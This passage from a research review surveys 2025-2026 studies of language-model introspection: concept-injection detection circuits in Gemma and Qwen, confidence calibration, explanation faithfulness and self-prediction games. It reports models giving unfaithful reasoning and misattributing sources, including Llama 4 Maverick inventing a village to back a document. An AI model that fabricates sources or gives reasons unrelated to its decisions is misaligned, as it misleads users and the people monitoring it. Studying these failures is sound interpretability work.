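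Lindsey then injected the bread vector into the activations that came before the forced reply. The model said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with a record of what it was about to say, rather than only rereading the conversation.

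In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest with injections slightly past the middle of the network. Injections at the layer that worked best for noticing injected thoughts had no effect here. Yet that layer was also the best in a third experiment, in which the model had to name an injected concept and copy out the sentence it was reading. Lindsey concludes that introspection in these models relies on more than one mechanism. He thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow circuits, each of which supports one ability and may reuse mechanisms unrelated to introspection.

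The difference in layers suggests separate circuits but does not prove them. Lindsey injected each vector at the layer it came from, so an injection could fail because the model does not represent the intended word at that layer, even if the same circuit does the checking. A better test is to find the components involved and interfere with them.

### Evidence carriers and gates in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections with no false alarms. They then replaced the output of each later MLP block, one at a time, with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 block had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Doing the same to attention layers had very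 little effect.

The researchers used transcoders to find the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards the answer "No", and called them gates. The typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active when the activations move far enough in either direction along a concept vector. When the researchers held the gates at their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the activity they have during an injection, Gemma reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no such effect. Gemma apparently answers "No" by default, and reports a thought when something suppresses the gates.

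A very large set of features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, suppresses the gates. The carriers are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection, and most gates are in layers 45 to 61. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection pushes the activations further in a particular direction. Some carriers respond to specific content, as a geological one does to "granite", and others to interjections or abrupt transitions in informal text. Returning all the carriers to their normal activity during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but no small group of carriers was essential. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, apparently because the carriers suppress the gate less for some concepts than for others.

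A single direction, which seems to be related to confidence, explains part of the difference between concepts that the model detects and those it misses, but far from all of it. If the explanation were simply that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes", then the difference between two concepts' vectors could trigger detection when added or when subtracted, but not both. Macar and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, and both worked in 23.3% of them.

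Naming the injected concept depends largely on different components from detecting it. Holding the gates at their normal activity cut detection by about three quarters, but reduced correct naming after a forced "yes" only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved as injections moved towards the last layers. The two tasks probably share some components, because with injections in the middle-to-late layers, Gemma more often named the concepts that it more often detected.

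The gating arrangement seems to develop in post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one. The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, which has a released version from each stage of training. It first distinguished the two cases after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Training it only to imitate good replies did not have this effect. The preference data did not need to cover any particular subject, so the ability looks like a by-product of learning to prefer some replies to others.

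This arrangement resembles the one behind hedging in Qwen3-4B, but the resemblance doesn't show that the components are the same. Even within Gemma 3 27B, the confidence signal reached the final colon before layer 45, which contains the block that matters most for detection. The two teams used different prompts, and neither tested whether the components overlap.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

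In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that correct naming doesn't come from detection. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

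Lederman and Mahowald think this suggests that the models notice a change and then fill in its content with a default, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they give their reasons. The wrong guesses alone can't establish this, because they come from trials in which the content didn't reach the model's report. A mechanism that sometimes delivers the content and sometimes delivers nothing would produce the same wrong guesses of "apple".

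Lederman and Mahowald's interventions are better evidence. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question. They replaced "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread". With injection at layer 35, Qwen then named the concept correctly 23.8% of the time, up from 6.1%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer, and the replacement caused no false alarms without an injection. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but after injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.

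The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names appeared later, from about 15 words in with injection at layer 20 to about 43 words in at layer 35. The model seems to detect early that something has happened, and may eventually produce the right word if the injection continues.

This could be consistent with the circuit in Gemma, even though some evidence carriers there respond to particular concepts, if the gates combine evidence about many kinds of content into a single yes or no. The early part of the circuit would then be sensitive to content, but the circuit's output would not identify that content, so the model would need another way to name it.

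Models also seem to notice changes that have no content. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that most of the models said "Yes" more often as researchers switched off more activations at random or added more random noise.

Yes-or-no questions can mislead, however. In the small models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested, injections raised the tendency to say yes just as much for unrelated control questions as for questions about the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found a partly similar problem in Qwen. With injections at many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether another model had received a thought as when asked about itself, so they focused on layers where this was rare. Even there, in one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was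 injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question than to these, so the bias doesn't explain all of its yes answers and some detection remains, but a raw detection rate can overstate it considerably.

### Gate heads and router heads

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids much of this bias, because the model can't answer correctly just by saying yes. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on a prompt with ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier words of its own to read and the experiment needed no judge.

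The models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over several kinds of label, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. The researchers had selected concepts that each model located well, so these rates do not apply to concepts in general. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not simply finding the largest disturbance.

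Changing the outputs of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, changed whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, influenced which position it reported. To separate the two roles, the researchers started with a run that had no injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. In a run with an injection, restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

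"Gate" means different things in the two studies. In Macar and colleagues' circuit, an active gate keeps the model saying "No", whereas Zou and colleagues' gate heads lead a model to report an injection when they respond to it. The components also differ, since attention hardly mattered in the Gemma 3 27B experiment by Macar and colleagues. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Zou and colleagues changed a single earlier token, and only attention can carry information from that token to the position where the model answers. In the Gemma experiment, the injection most likely reached that position directly. Both studies nevertheless found that the components that determine whether a model reports a change differ from those that determine what it says about the change.

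The size of a change poorly predicts whether a model will report it. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and draws most on the positions that match best. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but the gate heads' queries matched it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly.

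### When the answer lags behind the information

A model may have information that its activations have changed and still answer "No". Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training contributes to this by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses a request, and they removed this direction from Gemma 3 27B. With a fairly weak injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

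Gemma could have become better at telling trials with an injection from trials without one, or just more likely to say yes. Its results after the refusal direction was removed correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. Under the usual assumptions for d′, a model with the same score that said yes less often, and so detected only 10.8% of injections, would give false alarms in about 0.1% of trials without one. Many experiments would record that rate as zero. So removing the refusal direction may have made Gemma more likely to say yes without giving it any new information.

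*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) looked for such unreported information in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. Any detection therefore had to rely on what the model had stored from the earlier tokens. By default, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

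The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show roughly what the model would output if processing stopped there. The difference between runs with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two larger models, in trials where the models denied detecting anything.

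Changing the prompt recovered some of the lost signal. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. But the explanation itself may not have caused the increase. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text worked better than the document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy on the original question from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

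The Qwen model also retained some information about which concept it had received. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), and the researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits from a late layer. They identified "programming" almost every time but never "bread" or "cats". Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), which suggests the two partly overlap, but the correlation was not significant in two larger models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as injected.

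The gap between the information in a model's activations and the answers it gives can be much wider early in training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

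| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Layer of the injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (8.4 billion tokens) | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a probe could identify the location almost perfectly, while the model's answers were at chance. The released model had learned to report the location well in one setting and much less well in another. It learned this without post-training, whereas Gemma and OLMo 3.1 needed post-training to answer the yes-or-no question reliably. This difference makes sense if post-training mainly teaches a model when to say "No", because "No" is not an option in the question about sentences.

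A probe's success is also less impressive because a probe could already find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before training, when the network's weights were random. A strong change to one part of the input spreads to later positions through attention, even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could locate such changes from this easily available trace, without broader access to its own computation.

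### How much of this is introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections but question what the models are detecting. They found that probes on the input words could match models' self-reports, but this cannot explain success at concept injection, because the words are the same on every trial. They object instead that Lindsey's test cannot distinguish a model that detects "someone altered my activations" from one that detects only "something is unusual". The test includes only normal and injected trials, so both statements are true on exactly the same trials.

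To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but made the prompt itself strange. The prompt told the model, at length and in many ways, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on normal trials, but both often classified the strange prompts as injections. The researchers then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

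Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective if a change inside the network causes it and the model could not have inferred the change from the text, however the detector works. Performance on their own task is also harder to explain by strange input, because the model has to find one altered position in unaltered text. When they put the concept words among the ten tokens without an injection, the models rarely picked them out. However, a single word in a list is much less strange than a page about an obsession, so this is only a partial answer to Singh and colleagues.

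The three-way test also has another possible interpretation. A prompt about an obsession with poetry fills the activations with poetry, so an accurate monitor of the model's state might respond to both the prompt and an injection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could represent a state without identifying its source. A model could also have recognised the trials with strange instructions by reading the prompt, then used its ability to detect injections on the rest. Its failure may therefore reflect how it handled the question as much as its access to its own activations.

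The evidence for privileged access holds up against the objection. When the text is held constant, some models' answers still depend on changes to their activations that an outside reader of the text could not see, and the better controls rule out both a general tendency to say yes and a simple response to the size of the change. However, the objection does defeat the claim that a model recognises an injected thought as such. It is more accurate to say that the model registers something unusual and the prompt supplies the idea of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise do not claim to have shown second-order monitoring.

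Singh and colleagues suggest that the case would be stronger if a signal representing "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality and the rest of the network used it, for example to hedge or to lower its confidence. The results with dropout and noise begin to meet the first requirement. The second bears directly on whether self-reports share a mechanism, because if the network uses the signal, a disturbance that makes a model say "yes, I detect something" should also affect how sure it says it is. None of these injection experiments tested for that effect.

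## Whether the three kinds of report are accurate together

If self-reports share a mechanism, a model that is right about one aspect of itself should tend to be right about others, ideally on the same questions. Testing this requires collecting two kinds of report from the same model and scoring each against its own standard. Few studies do this, and most of those pair stated confidence with stated reasons. The main link to reports of internal states is a direction in one model's activations.

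### Confidence and the value of explanations

Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability gain, which is how much more accurately others predict a model's answers to similar cases when they can read its explanation. They also asked each model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and compared the gain at each level.

| Stated confidence | Number of predictions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Simulatability gain | Model's own answers that were right |
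|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 161,265 | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.119 | 0.573 |
| Medium | 229,999 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| Low | 7,862 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.045 | 0.678 |

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped more when the model was more confident, although its low-confidence answers were right most often. They conclude that a model's confidence can predict how faithful its explanation is without predicting whether its answer is correct.

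The low-confidence row is the weakest part of this evidence. Models gave a low rating in only 2% of cases, and several of the largest hardly ever did. Qwen 3 0.6B has by far the most precise low-confidence estimate, so this very small model probably supplied many of the low ratings. Its explanations are among the least useful at any level of confidence, so the drop to 0.045 may partly reflect which models gave low ratings. In Gemma 3 4B, low-confidence explanations were the most useful of all, with a gain of 0.331.

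Comparing high and medium confidence ratings is fairer, and the difference between them is small. Explanations removed about 37% of the predictors' errors when confidence was high and 32% when it was medium.

All eight proprietary models had a larger gain at high confidence than at medium. The difference was large in Claude Opus 4.5 (0.168 against 0.089) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.133 against 0.047), and smaller in GPT-5.2 (0.115 against 0.091). Of the ten open-weight models, five showed the same pattern and five showed the reverse. Model size doesn't fully explain this split. The gain in Gemma 3 4B was clearly larger at high confidence (0.185 against 0.116), while the gain in the much larger Qwen 3 32B was slightly smaller at high confidence (0.135 against 0.138).

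### The clear-cut cases explanation

The pattern in the proprietary models could arise without any self-monitoring, because the type of case could determine both the model's confidence and the usefulness of its explanation. Suppose a patient has nearly every risk factor for diabetes. The model diagnoses diabetes, rates its confidence as high and lists the risk factors. The next patient differs in one or two respects, and the diagnosis stays the same. Predictors without an explanation too often expect the answer to change, but a long list of risk factors suggests that a small difference won't matter, so the explanation improves their predictions a lot. With a borderline patient, the model rates its confidence as medium, and a small difference could change the diagnosis in a way that is hard to convey in a few sentences, so the explanation helps less.

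Without an explanation, the predictors were slightly less accurate at high confidence than at medium, although clear-cut cases might be expected to be easier to predict. This doesn't rule out the clear-cut cases explanation, because a predictor that expects too many changes will do worst on the cases where the answer is stable.

The mix of topics could also produce the pattern. Explanations were far more useful on the diabetes questions than on the moral dilemmas. If models give high confidence ratings more often on the diabetes questions, confidence will appear to predict good explanations overall even if it doesn't within either topic. Mayne and colleagues break the confidence results down by model but not by topic.

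Inconsistent answers can also limit how well a model's behavior can be predicted. When the researchers repeatedly asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions, its answers varied so much that even a perfect predictor could have removed only about 78% of the errors. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91%. If models are less consistent when they are less confident, their explanations will seem less useful in those cases, even if the explanations describe each decision well.

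Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations substituted from other models. They could separate these possibilities from real self-monitoring by splitting the results of that experiment by the confidence of the model that made the decision. If Claude's explanations also become more useful for predicting GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.2 is confident, the cases themselves are probably responsible. If the advantage of GPT-5.2's own explanations over Claude's grows with GPT-5.2's confidence, that confidence contains some information about how well GPT-5.2 has described its own decision. They could also check whether Claude's confidence on a case predicts the usefulness of GPT-5.2's explanation just as well as GPT-5.2's own confidence does.

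A model's own explanations had only a small average advantage over the substitutes, so the comparison would need a lot of data. For now, clear-cut cases seem the more likely explanation. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which factual questions are hard, so much of a model's confidence probably reflects the case itself.

### When a document contradicts the model

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared confidence and reasons in a setting where models often change their answers. The study gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each counted as two models, one with extended reasoning on and one with it off. Each model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from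 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer.

The wording of the prompt could change whether a model followed the document. One document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this when it saw the document after giving its own first answer, but rejected it when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge. Apart from the conclusion, its reasoning was almost the same both times, mentioning the comet that Seki helped to discover and his work as a guitar teacher. It also rated its confidence as 4 out of 5 both times, so in this example neither the rating nor the rest of the reasoning reflected the change in its answer.

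In 71 pairs of responses, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under the two prompts. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o cited specific facts when it received the document after giving a first answer, and said it lacked specific knowledge when prompted to rely on what it knew.

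Confidence was more closely related to the decision. On obscure questions, it averaged 2.98 when models followed the document and 4.42 when they rejected it. It was also slightly higher when the model had known the right answer beforehand (correlation 0.134). The subject's fame made no difference within this group. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should attend to expressions of confidence, not to the argument.

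The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks, because the measure of reasoning, the overall similarity of two paragraphs, is insensitive. If two paragraphs contain the same facts, replacing "this fits what I know" with "this contradicts what I know" reverses the argument but barely changes their similarity. The difference in similarity between changed and unchanged answers had a standardised size (Cohen's d) of 0.34, and the correlation between confidence and prior knowledge is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.27. So the best evidence of self-knowledge in the ratings is no stronger than the evidence that the reasoning changes with the decision.

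The order of the reply also matters, because a model's reasoning had usually settled whether it would follow the document before it rated its confidence. If the rating expressed only commitment to the coming answer, as Kumaran's results suggest, it would still predict whether the model followed the document. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the model may have produced the rating together with its rationale, and suggests varying the order.

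Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to be an exception, because its confidence had almost no correlation with its decisions across all prompts. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the relationship reverses when the prompt tells Claude to rely on its own knowledge. But that prompt was one of the two that produced the pairs, and on obscure questions under those two prompts the correlation was strong (−0.587, meaning that Claude followed the document less often when it was more confident). A more likely cause is a third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document. Under that prompt, models followed the document about 98% of the time and rated their confidence in the document, not in their own knowledge.

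The study also checked whether models gave the right source for an answer they had taken from the document. For seven of the models, a simple word search flagged 3.6% to 6.2% of such answers for falsely claiming that the model knew the answer independently of the document, and about 40% of those flags were wrong. By this measure, models usually reported at least the source of their answers correctly when giving their reasons.

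Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, at 15.2%. For example, it invented a Nebraska village called The Hague to support one document. But it also showed appropriate uncertainty most often when a document contradicted its first answer to an obscure question. It hedged or followed the document with low confidence in 69% of these cases, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. So a model can express uncertainty about an answer and still invent a source for it.

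### Guessing the age of a writer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, but the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. Each model matched the answers to the writers' ages and sexes and stated its confidence in each match. In most versions of the task, the model then saw the correct matches and explained its choices.

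| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 | 68 of 114 |

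The accuracy and average confidence are for the version with no information about where the texts came from. The last two columns combine several versions. Random guessing would give the right answer a third of the time.

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model. After seeing the right answers, it was also by far the most self-critical. It often named stereotyping as its mistake, and it opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that such explanations are plausible text that does not come from the process behind the judgment.

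However, DeepSeek V4's self-criticism may well be correct. The model attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 90% of trials, which is consistent with associating formal writing with age. A model can have a strong bias and still describe it accurately. If the self-criticism is correct, the model's reasons were roughly right and its confidence was useless. But the model gave its explanation after seeing the correct matches, and anyone who compared them with its guesses could have reached the same diagnosis. Asking for the reasons before revealing the matches would be a better test of self-knowledge.

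A habit of apologising after correction is a more likely cause of the difference between models than having more mistakes to explain, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. Lee counted mentions by searching for a word stem, which can't distinguish a confession from other uses of the word.

The correlations are hard to generalise because the study used only three texts. If a model is always most confident about one of them and always gets that one wrong, its confidence and accuracy will be negatively correlated, even if its confidence predicts its accuracy well on other texts.

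### Using confidence and predicting one's own answers

Models could also know things about themselves that they fail to put into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore replaces self-reports with two games that a model can win only by using such knowledge. The games test whether a model can use its confidence and whether it can predict its own answers.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions is in the prompt. To maximize the team's correct answers, the model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's accuracy on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. In many models, the decisions matched accuracy better than chance, but the correlation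 never exceeded about 0.3. When Ackerman replaced accuracy with the spread of the probabilities the model had given the answer options in the earlier test, the correlation reached almost 0.5 in the best model.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test without its earlier answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version that said the earlier answer had been lost. The score is

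lift = (changes after "wrong" − changes after "lost") / (1 − changes after "lost")

where changes are the share of questions on which the model gave a new answer. For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the real one would have a lift of 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38.

A model could raise its score without predicting anything, by picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for this in 12 models that return token probabilities. A model that avoids the answer it would have given should usually move to its second choice, and its answers shouldn't become more random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers, usually to their second choice, but they also answered more randomly.

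The models' rankings differ between the games. An earlier report on the same work, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4o and Grok 3 used their confidence in the Delegate Game on all four sets of questions, while GPT-4.1 was much weaker at this. So GPT-4o did well in both games, while GPT-4.1 did well mainly at predicting its own answers and Grok 3 mainly at using its confidence. Ackerman concludes that predicting one's own answers is a separate and rarer skill.

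The contrast depends on only a few models, and their failures may have other causes. GPT-4.1 tended to be confident when it was wrong and uncertain when it was right, so it may have had a poor confidence signal to use. Grok 3's more random answers don't prove that it failed to predict itself. A model's general inclinations also affect its score. For example, OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

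The two games may not be fully independent either. In the Second Chance Game, all the models with available probabilities were more likely to change an answer if they had been less certain of it at first. A model that simulated its earlier answer should be more likely to change the answers it was surest of, because it can predict those best. Uncertainty therefore seems to influence performance in both games, although success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other.

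*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction more broadly with a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench. Models had to predict a particular word of their own answer, predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, and identify which of several similar prompts had led to one of their replies. In a final task, a model wrote clues to a word for a fresh copy of the same model to guess.

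| Model | Predicting a word | Predicting a choice | Identifying the prompt | Guessing from clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 97.6% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

These are five of the ten models in the full results, and no model led on every task. Naphade and colleagues conclude that success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. Across all ten models, scores for predicting a word and predicting a choice correlate at about 0.56, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.9. Scores for predicting a choice and identifying a prompt correlate at about 0.01. Every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task hardly distinguishes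 between them.

On Introspect-Bench, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, which suggests that the scores partly reflect self-knowledge. But the scores also depend on other abilities, such as counting words and matching a reply to a prompt, so differences between tasks needn't come from differences in self-knowledge. The benchmark is therefore evidence that self-prediction may consist of several abilities. Because none of its tasks tests reports of confidence, reasons or activations, it provides little direct evidence about whether confidence shares a mechanism with the other self-reports.

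### A direction that resembles confidence

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides the most direct hint of a link between confidence and internal-state reports. The researchers divided their 500 injected concepts into 242 that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often and 258 that it usually missed, then subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first. Using the logit lens, they found that the resulting direction makes "facts" and "knowledge" more likely and "confused" and "ambiguous" less likely.

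The direction also separates ordinary text in a way that resembles confidence. Activations from prompts about coding, science and concrete objects lie towards the "knowledge" end, and those from prompts about self-correction and abstract ideas lie towards the other. In a sample of ordinary documents, scientific abstracts and legal texts scored high, while marketing copy and openly uncertain passages scored low.

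Swapping experiments show that the direction affects detection, but so does a good deal else. When the researchers changed the position of easily detected concepts along this direction to match that of a concept Gemma usually missed, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. The opposite swap raised detection of the usually missed concepts from 8.8% to 34.2%. Swapping everything except this direction had effects almost as large, lowering detection of the first group to 44.4% and raising detection of the second to 32.8%. A concept's position along the direction explained 31% of the variation in detection rates, while a model based on many later features explained 62%.

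The direction could also represent how concrete a concept is, or how easily the model can name it, rather than confidence. Gemma often detected concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and scorpions, and never detected irony or karma. Concepts whose vectors more strongly favoured their own names as the next word also tended to lie closer to the "knowledge" end (a rank correlation of 0.605). Even if the direction does represent certainty, that certainty is about the injected concept, whereas stated confidence concerns the model's evaluation of its own answer.

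Researchers trained five models to prefer tentative wording to firm wording, and this had no clear effect on their ability to detect injections. This is a little evidence against a simple link between confidence and detection, because the training should have changed detection if it depended on how confidently a model expresses itself. However, a model can learn to write "perhaps" without any change in the signal behind its confidence.

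Kumaran and colleagues found their confidence direction in the same model, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could measure the angle between the confidence and detection directions, although the experiments used different layers and token positions. Interventions would be more informative. If the two directions represent the same thing, pushing Gemma along the detection direction just after an answer should change its stated confidence, and pushing it along the confidence direction should change how often it detects an injection. Pushing it equally hard along random directions would show whether any large disturbance has these effects.

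### The evidence for each kind of sharing

If different kinds of report share an internal signal, they should fail on the same questions, even when those questions are equally difficult. The results for proprietary models in the explanation study partly fit this prediction, but nobody has yet held difficulty constant. The evidence for a shared signal is better within one kind of report, since the same features in Qwen3-4B support both hedging and abstention. The direction in Gemma is the best candidate for a signal that links confidence with internal-state reports.

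None of these studies disabled model components to test whether one circuit reports both the strength and the origin of an answer. Llama 4 Maverick expressed appropriate doubt but invented sources, which is weak evidence against a shared circuit. Such a circuit could still exist if it received good information about the answer's strength and poor information about its origin.

Post-training habits clearly affect individual reports. In the author-age study, the models' average confidence ranged from about 62% to 88%, but within each model, confidence poorly predicted which answers were right. It is less clear that one habit governs every kind of report. DeepSeek V4 expressed high confidence before it was corrected and apologized heavily afterwards, which looks more like two habits for two situations than one general habit of sounding confident.

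The rankings in Ackerman's games and Introspect-Bench count against a strong version of the idea that self-report is a single skill, though they mostly compare confidence with self-prediction, or one kind of self-prediction with another. Even if the rankings agreed more closely, general ability could be the reason, because newer and more capable models tend to do better in both of Ackerman's games. Training a model on one kind of report and testing it on another avoids this problem, because it compares the model with itself before the training.

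## What improves when models are trained to report confidence

Most training experiments test only how well models report confidence. Researchers train a model to give better confidence ratings, then check whether it also improves on new subjects or when expressing confidence in another way.

### How the training works

To train a model on confidence ratings, researchers need a target for each question, and a single right or wrong answer does not supply one. Steyvers and colleagues sample ten answers to each question from the model, find the most common one, and use the share of samples that match it as the target. They call this share the consistency score.

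One of their training questions asks what causes the colours in a soap bubble and offers ten options. Suppose the model picks option E, interference, in eight of the ten samples, so its consistency is 0.8. A target of 0.8 would be too high, because models often repeat wrong answers. The researchers instead take every question in the dataset with a consistency of 0.8 and find the share that the model answered correctly, which might be only 35%. The target is

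target = a(s) + ε

where s is the consistency score, a(s) is the accuracy observed at that score, and ε is a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The random number keeps the model from learning only a handful of fixed values. If it is 0.02 here, the model trains on the sentence "The answer is E and my confidence score is 0.37."

The answer key affects the target only through the average a(s). If eight samples had agreed on the wrong answer, refraction, the model would have been trained to give that answer with about the same confidence. The procedure therefore teaches no new facts. It needs repeated sampling only during training, since the finished model gives one answer and one rating.

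### New questions and new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on expert multiple-choice questions, trivia, and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy stayed at 21%, so easier questions or better answers can't explain the gain in AUC.

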